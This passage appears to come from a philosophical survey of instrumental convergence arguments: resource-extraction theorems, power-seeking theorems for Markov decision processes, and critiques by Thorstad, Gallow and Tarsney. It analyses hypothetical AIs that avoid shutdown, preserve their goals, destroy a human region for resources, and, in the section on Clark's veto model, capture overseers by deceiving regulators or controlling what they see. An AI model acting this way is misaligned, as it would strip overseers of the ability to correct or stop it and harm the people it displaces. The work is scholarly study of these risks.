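U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then carries out the feasible strategy with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever state the region ends up in, so it would act there only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

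Suppose an agent is indifferent to h, the region where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that produces at least one new resource and in which every action gives back at least what went into it. Let u be the highest total score the agent can achieve outside h without taking resources from h. The main theorem is that every optimal strategy extracts some resources from h if a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a strategy that scores more than u outside h, and the agent can spare whatever the cheap lunch needs.

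The score for h is constant, so only the score elsewhere can differ between strategies. Any strategy that takes nothing from h scores at most u elsewhere, while a strategy that uses the cheap lunch scores more than u, so its total is higher. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants in the other regions, which is why the result applies to so many goals.

Another theorem covers an agent that does care about h. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores that the agent could give to the state of h. If the extra resources let it score more than u + Δ elsewhere, it will still take them.

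### A worked example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose there are two regions with four bits each. The agent's own region reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. The human region, h, reads 1011, and the agent doesn't care what it reads. The agent starts with no energy but has plenty of time. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to get the energy to change the other two, so u = 2. If it burns bits in h, it can do better:

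| Bits burned in h | Energy gained from h | Most 1s in the agent's region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best strategy destroys the whole human region. The agent has no goal or sub-goal about humans and treats h only as four units of energy.

The example supports Soares's view that an indifferent AI would take the Earth's resources too, against the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that AIs would leave humans alone because resources are so abundant. Suppose the agent has 25 regions like its own, with 100 zeros in total. It can turn 50 of those zeros into 1s without touching the human region, h, and 52 if it burns h, so burning h still adds two points even though h is now a tiny part of the universe.

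The same numbers show how much concern for humans would be enough to protect them. Suppose the agent also gets c points if h ends exactly as it started. It will burn h if c is less than 2 and leave it alone if c is more than 2, whether it has 4 zeros to work on or 100. A fairly small preference can therefore protect a small region in a huge universe, which fits Christiano's point that even a slight preference could outweigh the gain from taking everything.

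An agent that cares about h could still be just as destructive as one that doesn't, if it values the wrong thing. For example, if it values 1s in h as well as in its own region, it will burn some of the bits in h and change nearly all the others to 1s, even though the inhabitants might have wanted to keep 1011.

### What the model assumes

The theorems are sound, but the agent they describe has many advantages. It knows exactly what every action will do and always finds the best strategy. It stands outside the universe, so nobody inside can switch it off or damage it. This also means the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Other agents exist only as parts of regions, and they respond predictably.

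The definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than it looks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later, but their formal definition requires every single action to return everything it uses, which rules out any initial loss. The idea extends naturally to actions that make up for their initial losses later, but mining a defended planet takes far more resources at the start than burning a bit. If the people in h could make burning their four bits take four units of energy, the agent would gain nothing by burning them.

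The main theorem also guarantees less than the example does. It implies only that the agent will do something in h that yields resources, which could be as harmless as collecting scrap metal that nobody wants. In the Bit Universe, the only way to get resources from a region is to destroy part of it, so extracting them always does harm. In the real world, an agent can often extract resources without harming anyone.

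Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would gain more resources from stripping Earth than it would use up in doing so. Each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things, and humans have found it easy to extract a surplus from these sources. They also consider J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser's suggestion that powerful AIs would behave well because trade and cooperation are convergent sub-goals too. In the model, an agent trades with humans only when trading yields more than taking what it wants. So Hall and Waser could be right about AIs roughly as powerful as humanity but wrong about much more powerful ones.

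That is a strong argument about an AI that people can no longer resist. Such an AI could do enormous harm with no sub-goal more complicated than getting energy. The model doesn't explain how an AI would get into that position, because its agent never has to persuade, outwit or hide from anyone. Later theorems about agents that keep their options open also leave out most of these interactions.

### Kruel's objection and Bensinger's reply

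In 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic of AI-risk arguments who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, challenged the assumption that the drives are simple. Kruel argued that they "constitute additional complexity" and would be as hard for designers to get right as any other goal.

Kruel compared chess with mathematics. Humans didn't evolve to do either, yet programmers found it much easier to build a good chess program than one that discovers interesting mathematics. Kruel thought this was because chess has a precise definition of winning, whereas mathematics has precise rules but no definition of success. Sub-goals like "improve yourself" and "acquire resources" seemed to Kruel more like mathematics. An AI would need to know what counts as success at each of them in every situation that arises on the way to overpowering humanity, and somebody would have to supply that knowledge.

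Kruel also thought that the predicted failure was strangely selective. He considered an AI that is brilliant at surviving and gathering resources, but disastrous for people, about as likely as a self-driving car that protects itself perfectly in a crash but runs over as many people as possible. In his view, engineers skilled enough to make the car protect itself so well would surely not get its treatment of people so badly wrong.

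Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, replied that "sometimes a more complex phenomenon is the implication of a simpler hypothesis". If an AI is very good at getting what it wants, and most things it might want require material resources, then it will tend to acquire resources without anyone adding this as a separate feature. Bensinger thinks an AI that needs great intelligence but has no use for resources would be the special case, because few goals require one without the other. He also accused Kruel of conflating the claim that a superintelligence is too hard to build with the claim that one would be safe if built.

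Yudkowsky makes the same reply with an example about air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean passengers have an innate urge to buy tickets. A separate desire for resources could even interfere with a paperclip maximizer's goal by leading it to hoard steel instead of turning it into paperclips.

Bensinger and Yudkowsky are right on this point. The bound on K(s | g, w) shows that a sub-goal needs no description of its own once there is a final goal, a world model and a general planner. Kruel's comparison with mathematics is also less convincing now, because AI systems do research mathematics and their designers did not first have to define what makes mathematics interesting.

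The car example fails for a similar reason. Kruel's car seeks out pedestrians, which would be a bizarre thing to build by accident. If the instrumental argument is right, we should expect something more like a car that takes the fastest route and ignores whoever is in the way. Its engineers would soon notice if it couldn't steer, because it would never reach its destination, but they might not notice that it ignores pedestrians if they had tested it only on empty roads.

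### What survives of the objection

Kruel had a point, because the planner and the world model still have to come from somewhere. The drives require nothing extra only if the AI already understands a great deal about the world and its own place in it, which a chess engine does not. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess moves that its designers defined. More computing power would let the program search that space more deeply, but it would never find the option of robbing a bank. The post grants that the argument wouldn't hold if the available actions went beyond chess. If a military drone that can identify and kill people were taught chess, it would be no surprise if it killed its opponent.

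Omohundro's talk applied the argument too broadly. It included almost every sufficiently powerful AI, and all the systems under discussion at the conference, on the assumption that they would keep learning and improving themselves. For many systems, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. Yudkowsky is more cautious. He argues that an AI will see more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it can achieve more with more computing power. Without that understanding, it might still learn to take actions that bring in more computing power if training repeatedly rewarded them. Yudkowsky judged in 2016 that the AI of the time was well short of meeting either condition.

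Kruel also doubted whether anyone would want to build an AI that needs such drives. Kruel asked what useful system would require all of them, and whether it would be easier to build one that does its job without them. Bensinger's reply doesn't settle this, because it only addresses what follows if somebody builds a general, goal-directed AI. Yudkowsky says explicitly that convergence is not a forecast. Developers might build AIs with limited tasks and a penalty for side effects, and such AIs would have little use for extra resources. Convergence implies only that developers would have to do this on purpose.

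The doubt is weaker now than it was in 2013, at least about breadth of knowledge. Because broad knowledge is useful, developers have trained language models on text that covers what Thorstad calls "nearly all areas of human knowledge". Such a model has information about computers, money and people whether or not its task requires it. But broad knowledge is only one of the conditions for harm. An AI could know how banks work and still have no goal that extends beyond its current task, or have other goals that rule out robbing them.

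Limiting an AI may also be harder than it sounds. One old proposal, from the economist Herbert Simon, is to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one good-enough plan is to build a second, powerful AI that pursues the goal without limit. The agent has no particular reason to choose that plan, but it also has no reason to reject it.

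## Whether the usefulness of power shows that AI would disempower humanity

Most of the sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed are ways of getting or keeping power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many later writers therefore treat power itself as the sub-goal that different agents converge on. "Get more power" is about as simple as a sub-goal can be. If this sub-goal were enough to make an AI disempower humanity, the harm would not require complicated sub-goals about people.

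### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power often run together:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control over its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of punishment, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The philosopher Gallow gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but won't pursue it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

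An agent that finds power useful will pursue it only if the downsides are acceptable and nothing else the agent wants rules it out. These conditions reduce the number of agents that would act on the goal "get more power", though they don't make the goal longer to describe. Whether this pursuit leads to catastrophe depends on how much power the agent seeks and who would be harmed. Most people want a salary, for example, but very few want to rule the world. "Get so much power that humans can never take it back" is still a short phrase, but it refers to humans, and an AI would have to know a lot about them to carry it out.

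An AI's goals could also be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is an AI that cares a little too much about whether humans drink green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that an achievable gain would outweigh the harm. The agent in the Bit Universe met this condition when it valued an intact human region at less than two extra 1s.

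### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument that power is useful. Its model has a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which may move it to another state, and receives a reward that depends on its state. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal. The agent always acts to maximize its reward over time, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

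Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can never return to the start, change rooms or leave shutdown. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in the upper corner and must move to the other one.

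Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. Subtracting R(s), the reward for s itself, leaves out what the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A corner of the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. The lower corner of the left-hand room has a power of about 7/12 for an agent that cares about the future almost as much as the present.

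The theorem is about what "most" reward functions favour, where "most" has a special meaning. A reward function's permutations are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. A permutation favours one choice over another if that choice would earn the agent more reward. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one choice over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first choice as favour the second.

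For example, suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have nothing. There are eight permutations:

| Where the reward is | Number of permutations | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | 1 | Shut down |
| Left-hand room | 3 | Go left |
| Right-hand room | 3 | Go right |
| Starting state | 1 | Makes no difference |

For every permutation of the rewards that favours shutdown over a given room, three favour the room. In the general proof, whenever a reward function makes shutting down better than going right, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a suitable state in the right-hand room makes going right better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many permutations must favour the room as favour shutdown. The same argument works whenever one choice leads to a copy of everything the other choice offers,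 and perhaps more. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who avoids the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive for now, even if they are nothing like the game's own score.

The eight-state world contains only the agent, so going right can't harm anyone else. To argue from the theorem that AI would harm people, one has to add people to the world and explain why the agent's options come at their expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it. They also write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense tends to disempower other agents.

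The result about most permutations also doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim about most "compactly describable" goals. The goal of making paperclips has a short description because it assigns rewards in an orderly way, and shuffling the rewards usually destroys that order. In a world of 1,000 states that all have different rewards, specifying a typical permutation takes about 8,500 extra bits. A majority of the permutations may therefore consist almost entirely of goals that nobody could state briefly, so it doesn't show whether seeking power is optimal for most simple goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that designers are more likely to specify some permutations than others.

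### Agents that fall short of the best strategy

The theorem covers only agents that always find the best strategy, which real AI systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace this assumption with a much weaker one. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B. The settings might be a utility function, or the rewards that developers use in training. If each setting that leads to A has n permutations of its own that lead to B, then at least n times as many permutations lead to B as to A.

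One example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings, in which the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Death gets the 10 in two of these and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a player that maximizes utility survives in twice as many cases as it dies.

An agent that picks one of the three endings at random also meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition, because two of the endings require it to stay alive. It therefore tends to seek power in their technical sense, even though it has no goals. This tendency can arise simply because more outcomes require survival than don't, so it doesn't show that the agent would make any effort to stay alive.

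The extension matters more for systems that people train to pursue goals. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room whatever rewards its trainers choose, so nobody can retarget it towards outcomes elsewhere in the game. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably learn to seek out different combinations of treasure. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because developers want AIs they can direct to many tasks. If that is right, the theorem applies to an AI because of the same flexibility that makes it useful.

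They also list situations in which their results wouldn't be cause for concern. An AI's goals might fit human interests, its decisions might not be retargetable, or its trainers might be able to retarget only its immediate actions, not the final outcomes. Like the original theorem, the extension doesn't show that keeping options open requires taking anything from people.

### Thorstad's objections

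Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the conclusion that an AI would tend to avoid shutdown, but not that it would try to disempower humanity. An AI that was trying to disempower humanity would probably avoid shutdown, because it couldn't succeed if someone switched it off, but an AI could also avoid shutdown for other reasons. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

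Turner could reply that people control the off switch, so an AI is safe from shutdown only if they can't or won't use it. This is reasonable, but it replaces a sub-goal that doesn't involve people with one that does. It also leaves open what the AI would do about people, since they might leave the switch alone because they are happy with the AI's work.

Thorstad also changes the eight-state example by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and, as before, a single state has a reward. In 100 of the 107 permutations, the agent now does better by going to Dreamland. By the reasoning behind the theorem, most agents would choose to go there.

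Thorstad thinks Turner faces a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, we could easily remove the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, yet the argument that they would avoid shutdown was based on the number of states.

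The best reply is probably to concede that a count of states can't support the conclusion by itself. Whoever writes down the model decides whether shutdown is one state or a hundred, just as the choice of language affects the length of a description. An AI that wants to make paperclips has no use for Dreamland's hundred ways of counting sheep, and it may still have good reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. This argument supports the conclusion for paperclips and many similar goals, but it relies on knowing something about the goals, and the theorem was supposed to help people who don't.

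Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the permutations of these values favour robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. The permutations matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with them, and whether an AI could have depends on its training.

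Turner and colleagues partly agree. They think we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power "in the absence of prior information", but they accept that we do have information, since designers try to choose good reward functions. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it depends on how difficult design is and no longer follows from counting the reward functions that favour power.

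Training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect the keys for their own sake. Thorstad doubts that these mistakes would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity, because the agents were very simple and a model trained on most areas of human knowledge can explain what is wrong with such behaviour. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is only weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation might still act differently when pursuing a goal.

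### An AI with random desires

Gallow asks what one could predict about an AI if one knew nothing about its desires. He models an AI called Sia and randomly draws a number for how much Sia likes each way the world could turn out. The draw doesn't favour any possible world over another, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the common average as the same distance below it. Knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help one predict how much it likes the others. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

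In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If it can only steal the town's electricity or watch the clouds, the odds of theft are even. With three or more options, it leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an option has a standard deviation of

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … )

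where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. For an option with a certain result, this is σ. For an option that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is only σ/2, because worlds that Sia likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain option is more likely to be the best of the lot, and also more likely to be the worst.

Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. The first is Sia's bias towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose Sia can later choose between prizes a and b if it keeps its desires, but will get a if it changes them. Sia might also care whether its desires change, so it has three possible futures to compare: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. It changes its desires only if it values the last of these most. If all three values come from the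 same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

Sia also prefers choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it can have one of ten prizes, which come up one per day, and it must take the last if it has refused all the others. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten it will wait.

This resembles the preference for keeping options open in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, improving technology or staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing Sia but offers the same choice again if Sia survives. If Sia commits to a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to play, because many plans begin with roulette and only one takes the safe option straight away.

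Removing humans might not give Sia more choices either. Agents tend to force decisions on one another, so Sia could face fewer decisions in a world without people. People's response to an attack could also be very unpredictable. Gallow stresses that a bias towards an action doesn't make the action likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

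These results are a serious problem for deriving a drive for resources from pure ignorance about an AI's goals. They are less of a problem for the claim about compactly describable goals, because random desires are about as far from compact as desires can be. Sia might love one world and hate another that differs from it by a single grain of sand. Resources help with making paperclips because more paperclips are always better, but Sia's desires have no such pattern. A defender of instrumental convergence can therefore say that AIs will not have random desires, but that is an assumption about which goals AIs will have, and it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

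### When an AI could get nearly absolute power

Tarsney also considers agents with randomly generated goals but is more favourable to the idea that they would seek power. In this model, an agent chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent picked at random is more likely than not to choose it. If an advantage widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates survival as a convergent sub-goal, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a dead one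 by doing nothing.

In real choices, getting some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. It could rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8.3% each. The table shows the expected value of each ability for two kinds of agent.

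| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the ability to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the ability to bring it about. We therefore need to know which kind of agent an AI is to predict which ability it would seek.

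An AI's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of getting absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an AI would try for it depends on the odds and on what it could lose. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.2 from leaving things as they are, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 20%, but if it expects 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney concludes that in a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check, we may learn little about AIs from the usefulness of power.

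Tarsney answers the point that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely" by saying that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. However, Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs' goals will resemble randomly generated ones, and expects that some agents might be averse to seeking power.

One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. If an AI and humanity were in that situation and the AI could easily win, a sub-goal as simple as getting more power might be enough to lead it to disempower people. Like the model of regions and resources,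 this argument doesn't explain how the AI would become so strong.

### Reasons and requirements

Two other criticisms concern what it would be rational for an AI to do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On this view, Bostrom's argument works only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, which depends on what "promote" means. Some accounts explain promotion in terms of probability, and others in terms of how well things fit the goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion.

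This is a good challenge to the claim that almost every AI would have a reason to gather resources without limit. It is weaker against predictions about an AI that chooses whichever option has the best expected results, because such an AI would gather resources whenever that option did, regardless of which account of reasons is correct.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser gives up its goal and stops making paperclips. Before the change, it hasn't failed to do anything its goal required. Afterwards, it no longer has that goal, so making no paperclips isn't a failure to pursue any goal it has. The argument shows that changing one's goals need not be irrational. But an AI that chooses among futures by counting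 the paperclips in them will normally keep its goal anyway, which is close to what Gallow found for random desires.

### The human veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the dispute about random goals altogether. Clark starts from the fact that people can override an AI at any time, by switching it off or changing its goal. Let X be how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss if that happens. The AI can then expect to achieve

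X − vL

which falls as v rises. Say the AI at the paperclip factory expects to make a million paperclips in a year if people leave it alone, with a 10% chance of an intervention that would cost 400,000. It can expect to make 960,000. If it could halve the chance of an intervention at no cost, it could expect 20,000 more.

Clark argues that this result doesn't depend on any probability distribution over goals, so Gallow's doubts about how to choose one don't apply. The calculation is indeed the same for every goal that meets Clark's conditions, but those conditions are demanding. The AI must maximise expected utility, and its goal must require it to keep running with the same goal for some time. The goal must not itself depend on the survival and welfare of the people who hold the veto. Finally, the AI must believe that their interventions neither reveal anything useful about its goal nor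 catch mistakes that it would otherwise make.

Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition, once these conditions are in place. But the uncertainty that a distribution over goals was meant to represent remains, because predicting whether a future AI will see human oversight as a hindrance still requires estimating how likely it is to meet the conditions. That depends largely on its goals and beliefs. For example, if the factory AI expects its overseers to catch expensive errors, it may make more paperclips with them than without them. Clark accepts that it isn't settled how common AIs that meet the conditions would be.

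Even an AI that meets every condition has several ways to respond. Clark considers accepting the veto, becoming so useful that people don't want to intervene, influencing them, and removing them or their ability to intervene. Compared with accepting the veto, a response gains the AI

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the response works, Δ is the expected loss it would then avoid, c is the loss from carrying out the response itself, and p is the probability that it provokes an intervention that would not have happened otherwise. The term d is the expected loss from the ordinary risk of intervention, and d′ is the loss from an intervention the AI has provoked.

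In the factory example, d is 40,000 paperclips. Suppose a lobbying campaign would mean 5,000 fewer paperclips but has an even chance of halving the risk of intervention, and a provoked intervention would mean 400,000 fewer. If the campaign has a 10% chance of provoking an intervention, the AI loses 31,000 paperclips on average by trying. If the chance is only 1%, it gains 1,400. The choice depends on what the officials would notice and how they would react, details that the AI's world model has to supply.

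Removing people is even less attractive to an AI that depends on them. The factory AI would lose the electricity, steel and repairs they provide. If that reduced its output by more than 40,000 paperclips, it would be worse off after successfully removing them than under the veto. Clark points out that this dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects the few people who hold the veto, because the AI could lock out a handful of overseers without interrupting its supplies.

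"Make an override less likely" is therefore another simple sub-goal that might or might not lead to harm. An AI could pursue it by working well and letting people see accurately what it does, so that they have good reason to trust it. It could also control what they see or prevent them from coordinating, which Clark calls capture. Overseers may not be able to tell from the AI's behaviour which it is doing.

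Clark argues that an AI could have a reason for capture even if it truly valued human welfare. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of eight billion people and it counts manipulation as a harm only to the person manipulated. Deceiving a hundred regulators would then do almost no harm by its own standards. It would have no reason to kill anyone and could leave people healthy and prosperous, but they would no longer be in charge. To take control this way, it would have to understand the regulators very well.

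## Whether plans that harm people are simpler than plans that spare them

The theorems about power concern what agents with various goals would do. Another argument is about plans, whatever the agent's goals. If almost every plan for achieving something very difficult would kill people, and the plans that spare them take longer to describe, we could predict harm from the difficulty of the task alone.

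### A plan drawn at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023), Rob Bensinger claims that a randomly chosen plan for inventing, for example, fast software that emulates a whole human brain would very probably kill everyone if carried out. He imagines writing every possible plan in a formal language, discarding those that wouldn't produce the emulation, and drawing one of the rest at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. By a plan, he means any sequence of actions, including thoughts and written answers, that pushes the world into a state that is hard to reach.

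Bensinger gives three reasons. First, emulating a brain is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and eliminates threats. Third, people are both a resource and a potential threat. Bensinger concludes that the danger comes from the task itself, not from a peculiar feature of the agent that performs it.

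The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument about bits in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation. Choosing whatever leads to a goal takes few bits to specify, while human values take many. Wentworth concludes that most plans that would cure cancer acquire resources in ways that are unfriendly to human values. He expects that someone who asked an AI that only answers questions for plans to cure cancer would have to read a great many before finding one that both works and spares people. He thinks many people imagine that, out of 100 plans, perhaps half would be reasonable.

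### Counting the bits

A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that lethal plans would dominate. The commenter guessed that the claim rests on there being more lethal plans than safe ones, because a plan to take over the world would still work with many small changes. But a fully worked-out takeover plan might be much longer than a modest plan, and under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves a plan's weight.

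Suppose there are 1,024 variants of a lethal plan, each 60 bits long, and exactly one safe plan that works. Each lethal variant has a weight of 2^−60, so together they have a weight of 2^10 × 2^−60 = 2^−50. These lengths are invented, and real plans would be far longer, but only the differences between lengths matter.

| Length of the safe plan | Its weight | Odds | Chance of drawing a lethal plan |
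|---|---|---|---|
| 45 bits | 2^−45 | 32 to 1 for the safe plan | 3% |
| 50 bits | 2^−50 | Even | 50% |
| 55 bits | 2^−55 | 32 to 1 for a lethal plan | 97% |

A difference of ten bits in plan length is enough to change near-certain safety into near-certain death. Ten bits is less than one English word, at the earlier rate of 16 bits a word. Nobody can estimate the length of a plan for brain emulation to within ten thousand bits, let alone ten.

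The variants also matter less than their number suggests, because a plan's total weight depends on how many bits it has to get right. The lethal plan has 1,024 variants because ten yes-or-no details make no difference to whether it works. Together they weigh as much as a single 50-bit plan that leaves those details out. A safe plan may have unimportant details too. If ten of the 55 bits in the safe plan were unimportant, its own 1,024 variants would have a total weight of 2^−45 and would outweigh the lethal variants by 32 to 1.

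It isn't obvious whether a plan that harms people has to get more right than one that spares them. A plan that starts by seizing resources can tolerate more mistakes later and doesn't need anyone's consent. But a plan that leaves society running can use existing laboratories, power stations and supply chains, and doesn't have to include a way to defeat the people who run them.

Bensinger's point that taking over makes success more likely adds only a little weight to lethal plans. If success is partly a matter of luck, keeping only the successes multiplies each plan's weight by its chance of success. A plan that works 98% of the time gains only one bit over a plan that works 49% of the time. If the steps for taking over the world take 20 bits to describe, they must make success about a million times more likely to offset those bits, which is possible only if the plan would almost certainly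 fail without them. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for aims so hard that modest plans have practically no chance.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debate with Yudkowsky was the starting point for Wentworth's conversation, questioned which aims are hard enough for the argument to apply. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. One reply was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves many people. Ngo agreed that these factors matter, but asked why the line should fall there rather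 than at tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky.

### How an AI selects its plans

Even with a perfect count of plans, we could predict nothing about an AI without some assumption about how it chooses among them. Alex Turner, who worked with several colleagues to prove the theorems about keeping options open, makes this objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. "Psychology" here means anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search method.

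Turner distinguishes two claims. The first, instrumental convergence, is that most goals make similar actions useful. The second, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's argument is closer to the second because it is about plans, not goals.

Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose that 100 plans would achieve each possible goal. If 90 of them are lethal, most successful plans are dangerous, but whatever their goals, AIs that reject lethal plans will choose from the other ten. Now suppose that only one plan for each goal is lethal, but it is the one most likely to succeed. Nearly all successful plans are safe, yet AIs that maximise their chance of success will all choose a lethal one.

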